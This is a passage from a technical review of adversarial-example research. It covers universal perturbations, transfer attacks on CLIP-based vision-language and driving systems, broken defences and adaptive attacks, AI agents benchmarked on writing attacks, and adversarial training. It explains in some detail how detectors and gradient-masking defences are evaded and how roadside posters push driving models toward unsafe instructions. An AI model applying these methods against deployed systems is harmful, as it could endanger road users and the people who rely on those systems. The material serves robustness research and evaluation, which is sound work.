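A higher q gives more weight to the outputs that change most, and they mainly used q = 10. The solution is a generalised singular vector of the stacked Jacobians. For one layer of VGG-19 and 64 images, that matrix would take about 30 terabytes to store, so they did not construct it. They multiplied a starting vector by the matrix and then by its transpose (with simple adjustments for the choice of norms), rescaled the result, and repeated. Software can compute both products without the full matrix. With a single image, and with the loss replacing the hidden layer, the method reduces to the fast gradient sign method.

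At an L-infinity budget of 10, Khrulkov and Oseledets's perturbations, computed from 64 images, changed 60% of labels on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50. With only 16 images, they changed 56% on VGG-19. Their method takes about one minute to reach 60%, while the original algorithm took about ten minutes to reach roughly 20% when they ran it on 128 images.

The account predicts that patterns aimed at early layers should work best and should transfer, because networks of all designs begin by detecting edges. The results broadly agree. The most effective patterns came from early layers and look like dense edges, and the one for VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 and ResNet-50 more often than those networks' own patterns did. The account also predicts that networks with larger singular values should be more vulnerable, but the evidence for this is weaker. ResNet-50 has much smaller values than the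 VGG networks and was the hardest to fool. But VGG-16 has larger values than VGG-19 in the four layers that the paper lists for both, even though VGG-19 has the higher top fooling rate. The method's fooling rate also levelled off at about 63%, well below what direct attacks on the output achieve, so disturbing a layer as much as possible is evidently not the most efficient way to change the label.

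On the other account, the network detects the pattern in its own right. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, fed VGG-19 an image, a perturbation, and the sum of the two. They compared the three lists of 1,000 logits using the correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect linear relation and 0 for none. When they added random noise to an image, the logits still had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the clean image. When they added a universal pattern made to produce the label "sea lion", that correlation fell to nearly zero, and the logits mostly followed those of the pattern alone, as if the photograph were noise added to the pattern. Untargeted universal patterns also outweighed the image, though less strongly. With perturbations made for one particular image, the logits stayed closer to those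 of the image.

If photographs are only background noise to the pattern, it shouldn't matter which photographs an attacker uses to compute it. Zhang and colleagues tested this prediction with eight target classes at an L-infinity budget of 10. Patterns computed from ImageNet caused GoogLeNet to assign an average of 59.9% of validation images to the target class. Patterns computed from three unrelated collections, two of everyday objects and one of places, achieved 58.9% to 60.0%, so an attacker doesn't need the training data. Blank white images and random noise worked less well as backgrounds, so an attacker still needs something like real photographs for the best results.

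Transfer to other networks is a harder test of this account. If the sea lion pattern contained features that any network would take for a sea lion, it should produce that label on those networks too. The pattern for VGG-16 made that network label 82.9% of images "sea lion", compared with 13.7% for the closely related VGG-19 and 0.01% for ResNet-152. It still changed 36.7% of ResNet-152's labels, but to other classes. Most of what produces the "sea lion" label is therefore specific to one network or family of networks, even though people can make out sea lion shapes in the pattern. The account resembles the broader theory that networks rely on predictive but fragile patterns in their training data, known as non-robust features.

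The geometric and feature accounts are compatible. A pattern that acts as a strong feature of one class raises that class's logit on nearly every photograph. The boundaries with that class would then have similar orientations across images, and the network would assign many of the altered images to that class, as the researchers observed on GoogLeNet.

### Training against universal perturbations

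The obvious defence is to train the network on images that contain such patterns. To test this on VGG-F, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations, added one at random to half of the training images, and trained the network for five more passes through the data. A new universal perturbation computed for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7% before retraining. When they repeated the procedure with ten new perturbations, the rate rose to 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

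One explanation, from their curvature analysis, is that the subspace of curved directions contains many nearly perpendicular patterns, so a network that learns to resist ten of them remains vulnerable to others. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues point to the training procedure, which kept the ten patterns fixed while the network changed, whereas ordinary adversarial training continually recomputes its perturbations. Recomputing a universal pattern from scratch at every training step would solve this but take far too long.

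Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, found a cheaper way. They began with a simpler attack, which maximises the average loss over a set of images:

maximise (1/N) Σᵢ min{loss(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), β}, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The loss on a single image has no upper limit, so without the cap β the attack could raise the average loss by making the network extremely wrong on one image while leaving the rest alone. The attack takes a gradient step on a small batch of images, brings the perturbation back within the budget, and moves on to the next batch. On Inception V1, an ImageNet network, it lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 19.8% in 482 seconds at an L-infinity budget of 10. The original algorithm, given the same 5,000 images and ten passes, took 9,856 seconds and lowered accuracy only to 40.7%.

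Shafahi and colleagues reported accuracy because they objected to the fooling rate, which also counts an image as fooled when the perturbation turns a wrong answer into a right one.

Their defence updates a single pattern δ throughout training. For each batch, it adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on images that contain δ, then changes δ by one step to increase the loss under the new weights. Training takes about twice as long as usual. They compared the result with other kinds of training on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget of 8/255. Their strongest attack on individual images was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and brings the perturbation back within the budget after each one.

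| Training of the network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a universal attack | Accuracy under PGD on each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| On single-step perturbations of each image | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD perturbations of each image | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| On a universal perturbation | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |

The PGD-trained network lost only about one percentage point to the universal attack, although its training wasn't designed for such attacks. A universal perturbation is one of the perturbations an attacker could choose for each image, so a network that withstands every perturbation within a budget also withstands the universal ones. For the same reason, a certificate covers universal perturbations within its radius. But robustness to universal perturbations doesn't imply robustness to those tailored to each image. The universally trained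 network was more accurate than the PGD-trained one on clean images and under universal attack, but its accuracy fell to 17.2% when the attacker could tailor the perturbation to each image.

Universal training is useful mainly when the perturbation budget is too large for ordinary adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues note that no ImageNet network at the time could resist tailored perturbations at a budget of 10. With universal training at that budget, AlexNet had 42.0% accuracy under universal attack, versus 3.9% after ordinary training. Its clean accuracy fell from 56.4% to 49.5%. A faster variant, which updates the weights and the perturbation from the same gradient calculation, adds almost no training time but had only 28.3% accuracy under attack.

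They also report 74.4% accuracy under universal attack for a larger network, ResNet-101. That is close to the 76.8% that an undefended ResNet-152 scored on clean images, so a stronger attack might well lower the ResNet-101 figure. Universal attacks have improved since 2018.

### Image-text models, driving systems and channel decoders

Many newer systems reuse an image encoder from CLIP instead of training their own image classifier. CLIP trains one network on images and another on captions, so that matching images and captions produce similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. It classifies a picture by comparing the picture's embedding with those of short descriptions of the classes. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, often feed the output of a CLIP image encoder into a language model. A pattern that disrupts these encoders could therefore affect many products.

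Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, computed universal perturbations without access to the systems they attacked. They looked for one pattern that changes the embeddings of ImageNet images as much as possible across a pool of up to 64 public CLIP encoders. Computing gradients for the whole pool at every step would be slow, so the attack uses only a few encoders at a time. It favours those that the current pattern disrupts least, and occasionally returns to ones it has seldom used. The L-infinity budget was 12/255, three times the standard one for ImageNet, and all the tests were digital.

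Huang and colleagues define success rate as the relative drop in a system's score, rather than as a fooling rate. If the pattern lowers accuracy from 60% to 30%, for example, the success rate is 50%. Across nine encoders outside the pool and eight image datasets, the drop averaged 75.6%, compared with 51.6% for the best earlier method. Their average on ImageNet alone was 63.4%.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the variety of encoders, and little from the selection rule. The attack achieved 48.4% with one encoder and 66.9% with random selection from a pool of 16. The selection rule added another 2.3 percentage points.

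The patterns also degraded four vision-language models. On a standard set of photographs, caption scores fell by 64.1% for BLIP2, 53.3% for OpenFlamingo, 29.6% for LLaVA and 28.6% for MiniGPT-4. The effect on question answering varied more, and MiniGPT-4's score fell by only 4.0% on one set of questions. These are open models from 2023, so the figures don't show how the leading models of 2026 would fare.

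The patterns offer some support for the feature account. Huang and colleagues didn't aim for any particular class, but many patterns look like buildings mixed with scraps of text. The encoders, though, match them with quite different concepts, such as objects related to cheese. Encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures produced patterns that look like aerial pictures.

Driving systems built on vision-language models are a more worrying target. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari et al., 2026) attacks three of them, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, with roadside posters. The threat model is different because the attacker may change the poster as much as they like but nothing else in the scene, so the limit is on size and position instead of a norm. In one scene, the poster hangs on a bus shelter as the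 car approaches a pedestrian on a crossing, and takes up 5% to 7% of the image's width when the car must decide to brake. In the other, it covers a billboard beside a highway.

The attack needs no gradients. It tries small random changes to the poster, submits the resulting scenes to the driving system, and shifts the poster towards the changes that bring the system's reply closer to a chosen unsafe instruction, such as to accelerate because the road is clear. This takes about 6,000 queries. The attack also slightly varies the poster's position, brightness and contrast to prepare for real viewing conditions.

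Posters designed for one system produced the unsafe recommendation in 71.7% to 85.7% of video frames on that system, and in 58.3% to 74.3% on the other two. A single poster designed for all three succeeded in 64.3% of frames on Dolphins, 69.8% on OmniDrive and 63.5% on LeapVAD. Fernandez and colleagues traced more than three quarters of the vulnerability to the image encoders, which fits the results on CLIP.

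Fernandez and colleagues call these patches physical, but they tested them only in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each test consisted of five runs with 8 to 12 frames each, so the percentages are based on a few dozen frames. The baseline runs had no patch, so they don't show how much an arbitrary pattern in the same place would have changed the recommendations. Printed universal patches can work outside a simulator. The paper cites a 2017 experiment in which Brown and colleagues used them to fool ordinary image classifiers. But simulator tests can't establish whether a poster would have this effect on a real car with one of these driving systems.

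Some driving networks output a steering angle instead of a label, so *UniAda* (2026) measures an attack by how far it moves the predicted angle. In its illustration of such an attack, an imperceptible perturbation moves the prediction from 0.1 to 21 degrees. A universal perturbation has to cause a large shift on nearly every frame.

The same methods apply outside vision. A channel decoder recovers a message from a signal distorted by noise during transmission, and engineers have begun to train neural networks for this task. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) defines two attacks that add one fixed perturbation to every received signal. UAP-Grad repeatedly averages the gradients over many signals, takes a step, and brings the perturbation back within its size limit, much like Shafahi and colleagues' attack on images. UAP-PCA instead collects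 one smoothed gradient per signal and computes a shared direction from all of them at once, much as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did with the normals to an image classifier's decision boundary.

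## 2015 to now: defences that failed and how testing improved

Defensive distillation was another early defence. Unlike early adversarial training, which changed the training images, it changed the labels. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network on the original labels and recorded the probabilities it gave for each training image. A badly written 7, for example, might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1". They then trained a second network of the same design on those probabilities instead. While training both networks, they divided the logits by a constant T, the temperature, to spread the probabilities more evenly. After training the second network, they set T back to 1.

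Distillation appeared to work very well. An attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount succeeded in 95.89% of attempts on an ordinary MNIST network but 0.45% on a distilled one. On CIFAR-10, distillation reduced the success rate from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, and some gradients shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

A year later, Carlini and Wagner attacked distilled networks on both datasets, succeeded every time, and traced the earlier results to those tiny gradients. They found that a network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. At a temperature of 1, logits that would have been 5, 3 and 1 become 500, 300 and 100. Softmax then gives the second class a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss also rounds to zero, so attacks that follow it stop immediately.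 Dividing the logits by 100 again doesn't change the predicted class, and it was enough to make the old L-BFGS attack work. Carlini and Wagner's attacks avoided the problem by using the logits directly. These attacks needed somewhat larger perturbations than on ordinary networks, with an average L2 length of 0.60 instead of 0.33 on CIFAR-10, but raising the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST had no effect on the size required.

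### Masked gradients

A defence masks gradients when it makes them useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a classifier rounds its single input x to the nearest tenth, then answers "dog" if the result is at least 0.5 and "cat" otherwise. At x = 0.44 the rounded value is 0.4, so the answer is "cat". Moving x to 0.439 or 0.441 doesn't change the rounded value, so the slope is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. But there is still an adversarial example nearby, because raising x to 0.46 changes the answer to "dog".

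An attacker can get around the rounding in at least two ways. The attacker can keep the rounding when computing the output but treat it as "output equals input" when computing the slope. The slope then points upwards, and a few small steps reach 0.46. The attacker can also compare outputs over a wider interval. The inputs 0.41 and 0.47 round to 0.4 and 0.5, which shows the attacker which way to move without any gradient.

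### Detecting perturbed inputs

Because classifying perturbed images correctly was hard, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers and evaded all of them. Five of the methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One of the detectors was a second network that read the hidden layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier. It caught 99% of images made with simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that took no account of the detector, the best version they could train caught 81%, while also rejecting 28% of clean images. To evade the detector deliberately, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier by adding an eleventh class, "adversarial", with the logit

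(D(x) + 1) × (the largest of the ten ordinary logits)

where D(x) is positive when the detector flags the image. The extra class then wins exactly when the detector would reject the image, so a standard targeted attack on the merged network fools both parts at once. The average perturbation grew from 0.169 to 0.227 in L2 length and remained invisible.

Some detectors relied on quirks of the data. One flagged MNIST images that varied in directions where real digits hardly vary. These directions were mostly border pixels, which are blank in almost every digit but slightly grey after a typical attack, and the difference vanished on CIFAR-10. Another detector measured how typical an image's hidden-layer values were, but on CIFAR-10 the perturbed image looked more typical than the original 80% of the time. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) used small perturbations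 to defeat combinations of weak defences, including detectors, and found the combinations not much harder to fool than their parts.

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, later gave a theoretical reason for doubting strong detection claims. Suppose a classifier with a detector is robust on a photograph x of a frog at budget ε. It accepts x and answers "frog", and for every perturbed version within ε it either answers "frog" or rejects the input. From this one can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2:

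1. Given an input u, search all the points within ε/2 of u for one that the detector accepts.
2. Return the label of that point.

If u is the frog photograph x with a perturbation of at most ε/2, the search must succeed, because x is one of the points searched. Every other point searched lies within ε of x, so any that the detector accepts also has the label "frog".

Nobody can run this classifier on real images, because it has to search a region with thousands of dimensions. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector where no fast, robust classifier exists. It is still useful for checking published claims. Tramèr looked at 13 detectors and found that the reported results for 11 of them would imply a classifier, however slow, far more robust than any known. This doesn't prove the results wrong, but weak evaluation is the more likely explanation.

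### The defences of 2018 and 2020

Masked gradients were common even in peer-reviewed work. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their accuracy below the reported level.

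Athalye and colleagues dealt with non-differentiable steps as described above, by substituting a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Random defences need another technique. One defence resized each image by a random amount and padded it with zeros, so a gradient computed for one random choice was of little use for the next. Its designers had called an attack over many of these choices "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random choices at each step. Accuracy fell to zero even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

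Evaluations then improved, and by 2020 nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen such defences from major conferences and still reduced the robustness of every one. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

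The table gives five examples from the two studies, all at an L-infinity budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | Dataset | Reported accuracy under attack | After a tailored attack | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
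| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes | CIFAR-10 | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. k-Winners-Take-All is designed to destroy the gradient. It keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, a tenth of them in the version tested, and sets the rest to zero. Changing the input by less than 0.1% could make the logits jump, so the gradient at any one point was a poor guide to how the logits changed nearby. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps.

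Both of these defences made adversarial training worse. In Athalye and colleagues' tests, PGD-based adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on its own and 30% when combined with thermometer encoding. Training on perturbed images works only if the attack that generates them is strong, and thermometer encoding had weakened that attack.

The 2020 study also shows why attacks reused from other work fail. One detector compared an image's logits with and without added noise, and its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. PGD tends to produce images that the network classifies with abnormally high confidence. Attacks that minimise the perturbation produce images abnormally close to the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label. The detector caught both kinds of image. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a real image of another class and perturbed the input until its logits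 matched that image's. After they also averaged over the noise, the attack always fooled the classifier and the detector caught none of the images.

Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs of masked gradients:

- single-step attacks do better than iterative ones;
- black-box attacks do better than white-box ones;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images;
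- random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

The defence based on error-correcting codes, which combines many networks, clearly shows the third sign. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. With that budget an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier should beat the 10% expected from guessing. The designers had taken the graph of these results as evidence that their defence did not mask gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that researchers had begun to treat the list of signs as a conclusive test, although some defences mask gradients without showing them.

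### AutoAttack and its limits

By 2021 more than 3,000 papers had appeared on adversarial examples, according to *RobustBench*, far too many for specialists to design an attack for every defence. Designers who ran standard attacks themselves could also choose poor settings. One of the thirteen defences had faced PGD with only ten steps. AutoAttack needs no such choices. It runs four attacks in order, each on the images that survived the previous ones:

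1. PGD with automatically adjusted step sizes, using the ordinary training loss.
2. The same attack with a loss based on a ratio of differences between logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so the effect that protected distilled networks no longer helps.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class.
4. Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random square-shaped changes and keeps the ones that help. It needs no gradient.

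This is enough to expose many weak defences. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, four defences from 2019 and 2020 have robust accuracies of 0.00%, 0.26%, 0.28% and 1.35%, although they classify 89% to 94% of clean images correctly. Two of them had appeared at major conferences.

The leaderboard's rules exclude networks that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation loop on each input, because no standard attack is reliable against them. The fixed test still overrates some defences that the rules allow. For example, the score of k-Winners-Take-All fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when the benchmark's team reran Square Attack.

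Two more recent entries modify networks that have their own scores, so the gain from each modification can be measured. One added a component based on differential equations to a network with 66.56% robust accuracy, which rose to 71.28% under AutoAttack. Perturbations made for the original network and transferred to the new one lowered the accuracy to 64.20%. The other, MeanSparse, modifies the network at the top of the leaderboard. It raised that network's AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack using a smooth approximation of the added operation lowered it to 73.10%. Both apparent gains disappeared under attacks that took the new component into account, so a robust accuracy for a new kind of defence means little until attacks designed for that defence have failed to lower it.

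### Purification and ensembles

PixelDefend, in the table above, used an image generator to redraw each input as a more probable image before classifying it. Later defences used this approach, called purification, with better generators. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) added enough random noise to an image to drown out a small perturbation, then removed the noise with a diffusion model, a generator trained to turn noise into pictures step by step. The paper reported about 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using an ordinary classifier on the purified images.

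Diffusion-based purification is random, and taking gradients through its many denoising steps requires a lot of computation. AutoAttack is least reliable under these conditions. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed gradients through a shorter version of the process and averaged them over the randomness. The defence's accuracy fell below 50%, a large drop but still far better than PixelDefend's. Denoisers are also used in randomized smoothing, whose guarantee comes from a proof and doesn't depend on which attacks have been tried.

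An ensemble defence also failed under adaptive attacks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, gave a network noisy copies of each image at several resolutions and combined predictions from many of its layers. They reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack without adversarial training, close to the top of the leaderboard. Perturbations made against the network also resembled the target class to human viewers, which seemed to support the claim of robustness. Within months, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, found that the randomness and the way of combining predictions masked the gradients. Standard adaptive techniques reduced accuracy to below 15%.

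### Attacks designed by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own. Language-model agents that write and run code have since weakened that conclusion. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave such agents the code of published defences and asked them to produce working attacks. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the defences that teachers had rewritten as clean exercises, and 37% of those in researchers' original code. The best single model reported, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the defences in original code.

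In an earlier version of the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues counted a defence as broken if its accuracy under attack fell below half its clean accuracy. Of 51 real implementations, the best agent at the time got 31 running in a usable form, made 22 differentiable, produced a working single-step attack on 13 and broke 11. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never found the right fix. Some of the difficulty had little to do with robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have.

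These results come from models released by mid-2025. Agents have since become much better at long software tasks, so current ones would probably succeed more often. Breaking an entry doesn't prove that the original defence fails, because some of the implementations are simplified or use poor settings.

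## 2017 to now: adversarial training and what it costs

Both of the defences whose accuracy Athalye and colleagues could not reduce in 2018 were forms of adversarial training. Most later work builds on the version by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They began with an objective instead of a particular attack:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

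Here E is the average over images and their labels. The attacker tries to solve the inner maximisation, and the designer the outer minimisation. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no perturbation within the budget can make the network misclassify it.

For each batch of training images, the procedure is:

1. Start from a random perturbation δ within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the perturbed image, and replace δ with δ + α sign(g), where α is the step size.
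3. Project δ back into the budget by cutting any value above ε to ε and any value below −ε to −ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Update the weights with one ordinary training step on the perturbed images and their correct labels.

Steps 1 to 4 make up projected gradient descent (PGD). For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2/255, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Each weight update then needs eight gradient calculations instead of one, so training is several times slower.

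### Why the weights should follow the worst perturbation

Step 5 holds the perturbation fixed, although the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this. If φ(θ) is the loss at the worst perturbation δ*, and that perturbation is unique, then

gradient of φ(θ) = gradient of loss(θ, x + δ*, y) with δ* held fixed

Suppose a network has a single weight θ and the attacker has only two perturbations. The loss is 2 − θ under perturbation A and 1 + 3θ under perturbation B. At θ = 0, A gives the higher loss, so gradient descent on that loss increases θ. Raising θ to 0.1 reduces the worst loss from 2 to 1.9. But if the attack had found only B, training would have lowered θ, say to −0.1. The measured loss would have fallen from 1 to 0.7, while the true worst loss would have risen from 2 to 2.1.

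PGD can also miss the worst perturbation, because the loss has many local maxima. If PGD finds only a local maximum, the theorem guarantees progress only against perturbations in some region around it. The evidence that this is good enough comes from experiments. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a few test images. The resulting perturbations were nearly perpendicular to one another, but their losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients.

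The conjecture has held up fairly well for CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues reported 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under their strongest PGD attack. RobustBench lists their network at 87.14% clean and 44.04% under AutoAttack, so a much better set of attacks lowered accuracy under attack by less than two points. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, their network scored 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under 100-step PGD from 20 random starts.

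### The role of network size

Mądry and colleagues also trained a standard residual network for CIFAR-10 and a version with layers ten times as wide.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Under a single-step attack | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | Single-step | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
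| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on single-step perturbations failed in the same way as the example with A and B.

PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points for the standard network and 7.9 points for the wide one. A robust network has to predict the same class throughout a box around each image, which requires a more complicated decision boundary than separating the images alone. Very small MNIST networks learned to classify the digits under ordinary training, but under PGD training they ended up predicting the same class for every image.

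### TRADES

Plain adversarial training uses only perturbed images, so it gives the designer no direct control over how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of clean images that the network misclassifies, and the boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Based on the leaderboard figures, Mądry and colleagues' network has a natural error of 12.86% and a boundary error of 43.10%, which add up to an error under attack of 55.96%. Most of its errors under attack are therefore on images it classifies correctly when they are unaltered.

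Their method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part:

minimise the average of loss(θ, x, y) + β max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(p(x), p(x + δ))

p(x) is the network's list of probabilities for image x, and D measures how much two lists differ. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the usual choice for D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the lists agree. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the output within the budget, whether or not the answer is correct. Because the second term doesn't involve the label, it can also use unlabelled images. The attack has to start from a little random noise, since at δ = 0 D is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

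The weight β sets how much clean accuracy to trade for robustness. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 1 on a ResNet-18, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 26.5% to 44.7% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it further to 5 added only 6.0 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points. On a larger network with β = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network under the same attack. The larger TRADES network's AutoAttack score on the leaderboard is 53.08%.

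### Robust overfitting

Much of that improvement depended on when training stopped. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that during adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) and then declines, even as the loss on perturbed training images keeps falling. They named this robust overfitting. In ordinary deep learning, by contrast, training for longer seldom harms test accuracy.

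| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy during training | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | L-infinity, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | L-infinity, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Zhang and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of about 56.6% for TRADES, using a network near its peak. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best point, scored 57.7% with Zhang and colleagues' architecture and attack. The two methods are also almost level on the leaderboard, where early-stopped PGD training scores 53.42%.

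Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point using 1,000 held-out training images, since choosing it on test images would inflate the result. Robust accuracy was only 0.2 points lower than when test images were used. When training ran to the end, penalties on large weights, masking part of each image and blending pairs of images all did worse than early stopping. Wider networks were more robust but still overfitted. The only clear improvement over early stopping alone came from combining it with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier, which raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 53.1% to 59.8%.

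### A model in which accuracy and robustness conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued that some loss of clean accuracy may be unavoidable. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

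With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. Their average then centres on −0.03y, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The attacker cannot turn x₁ from +1 into −1 with the same budget, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

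No classifier can combine the two strengths. Take an example with label +1 and x₁ = +1. The attack gives its weak features the distribution that belongs to label −1, so it looks exactly like a clean example of class −1 whose x₁ happens to be wrong. Such exceptions make up 5% of clean data, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can label at most a fifth of them +1. It therefore labels at most a fifth of the attacked examples correctly, which limits its robust accuracy to 0.95 × 20% = 19%. If clean accuracy is 96%, the limit rises to 76%.

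More data would not remove the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness, because it comes from the data distribution itself. In experiments on real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but lowered it on the full datasets.

### Whether real images have this conflict

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, objected that the classes in this model overlap, unlike those in real image datasets. They measured the L-infinity distance between each training image and the nearest training image of another class. On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.212, nearly seven times the budget of 0.031. After they set aside a few duplicates and very noisy images, the classes in the other three datasets were also separated by more than twice the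 budget.

This kind of separation guarantees that a robust and accurate classifier exists. Suppose a classifier measures the distance from the input to every possible image of each class and picks the nearest class. If the classes are 0.212 apart, an image perturbed by 0.031 is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other, so the classifier always labels it correctly. But nobody has a list of every possible image, so the theorem doesn't provide a way to train such a classifier.

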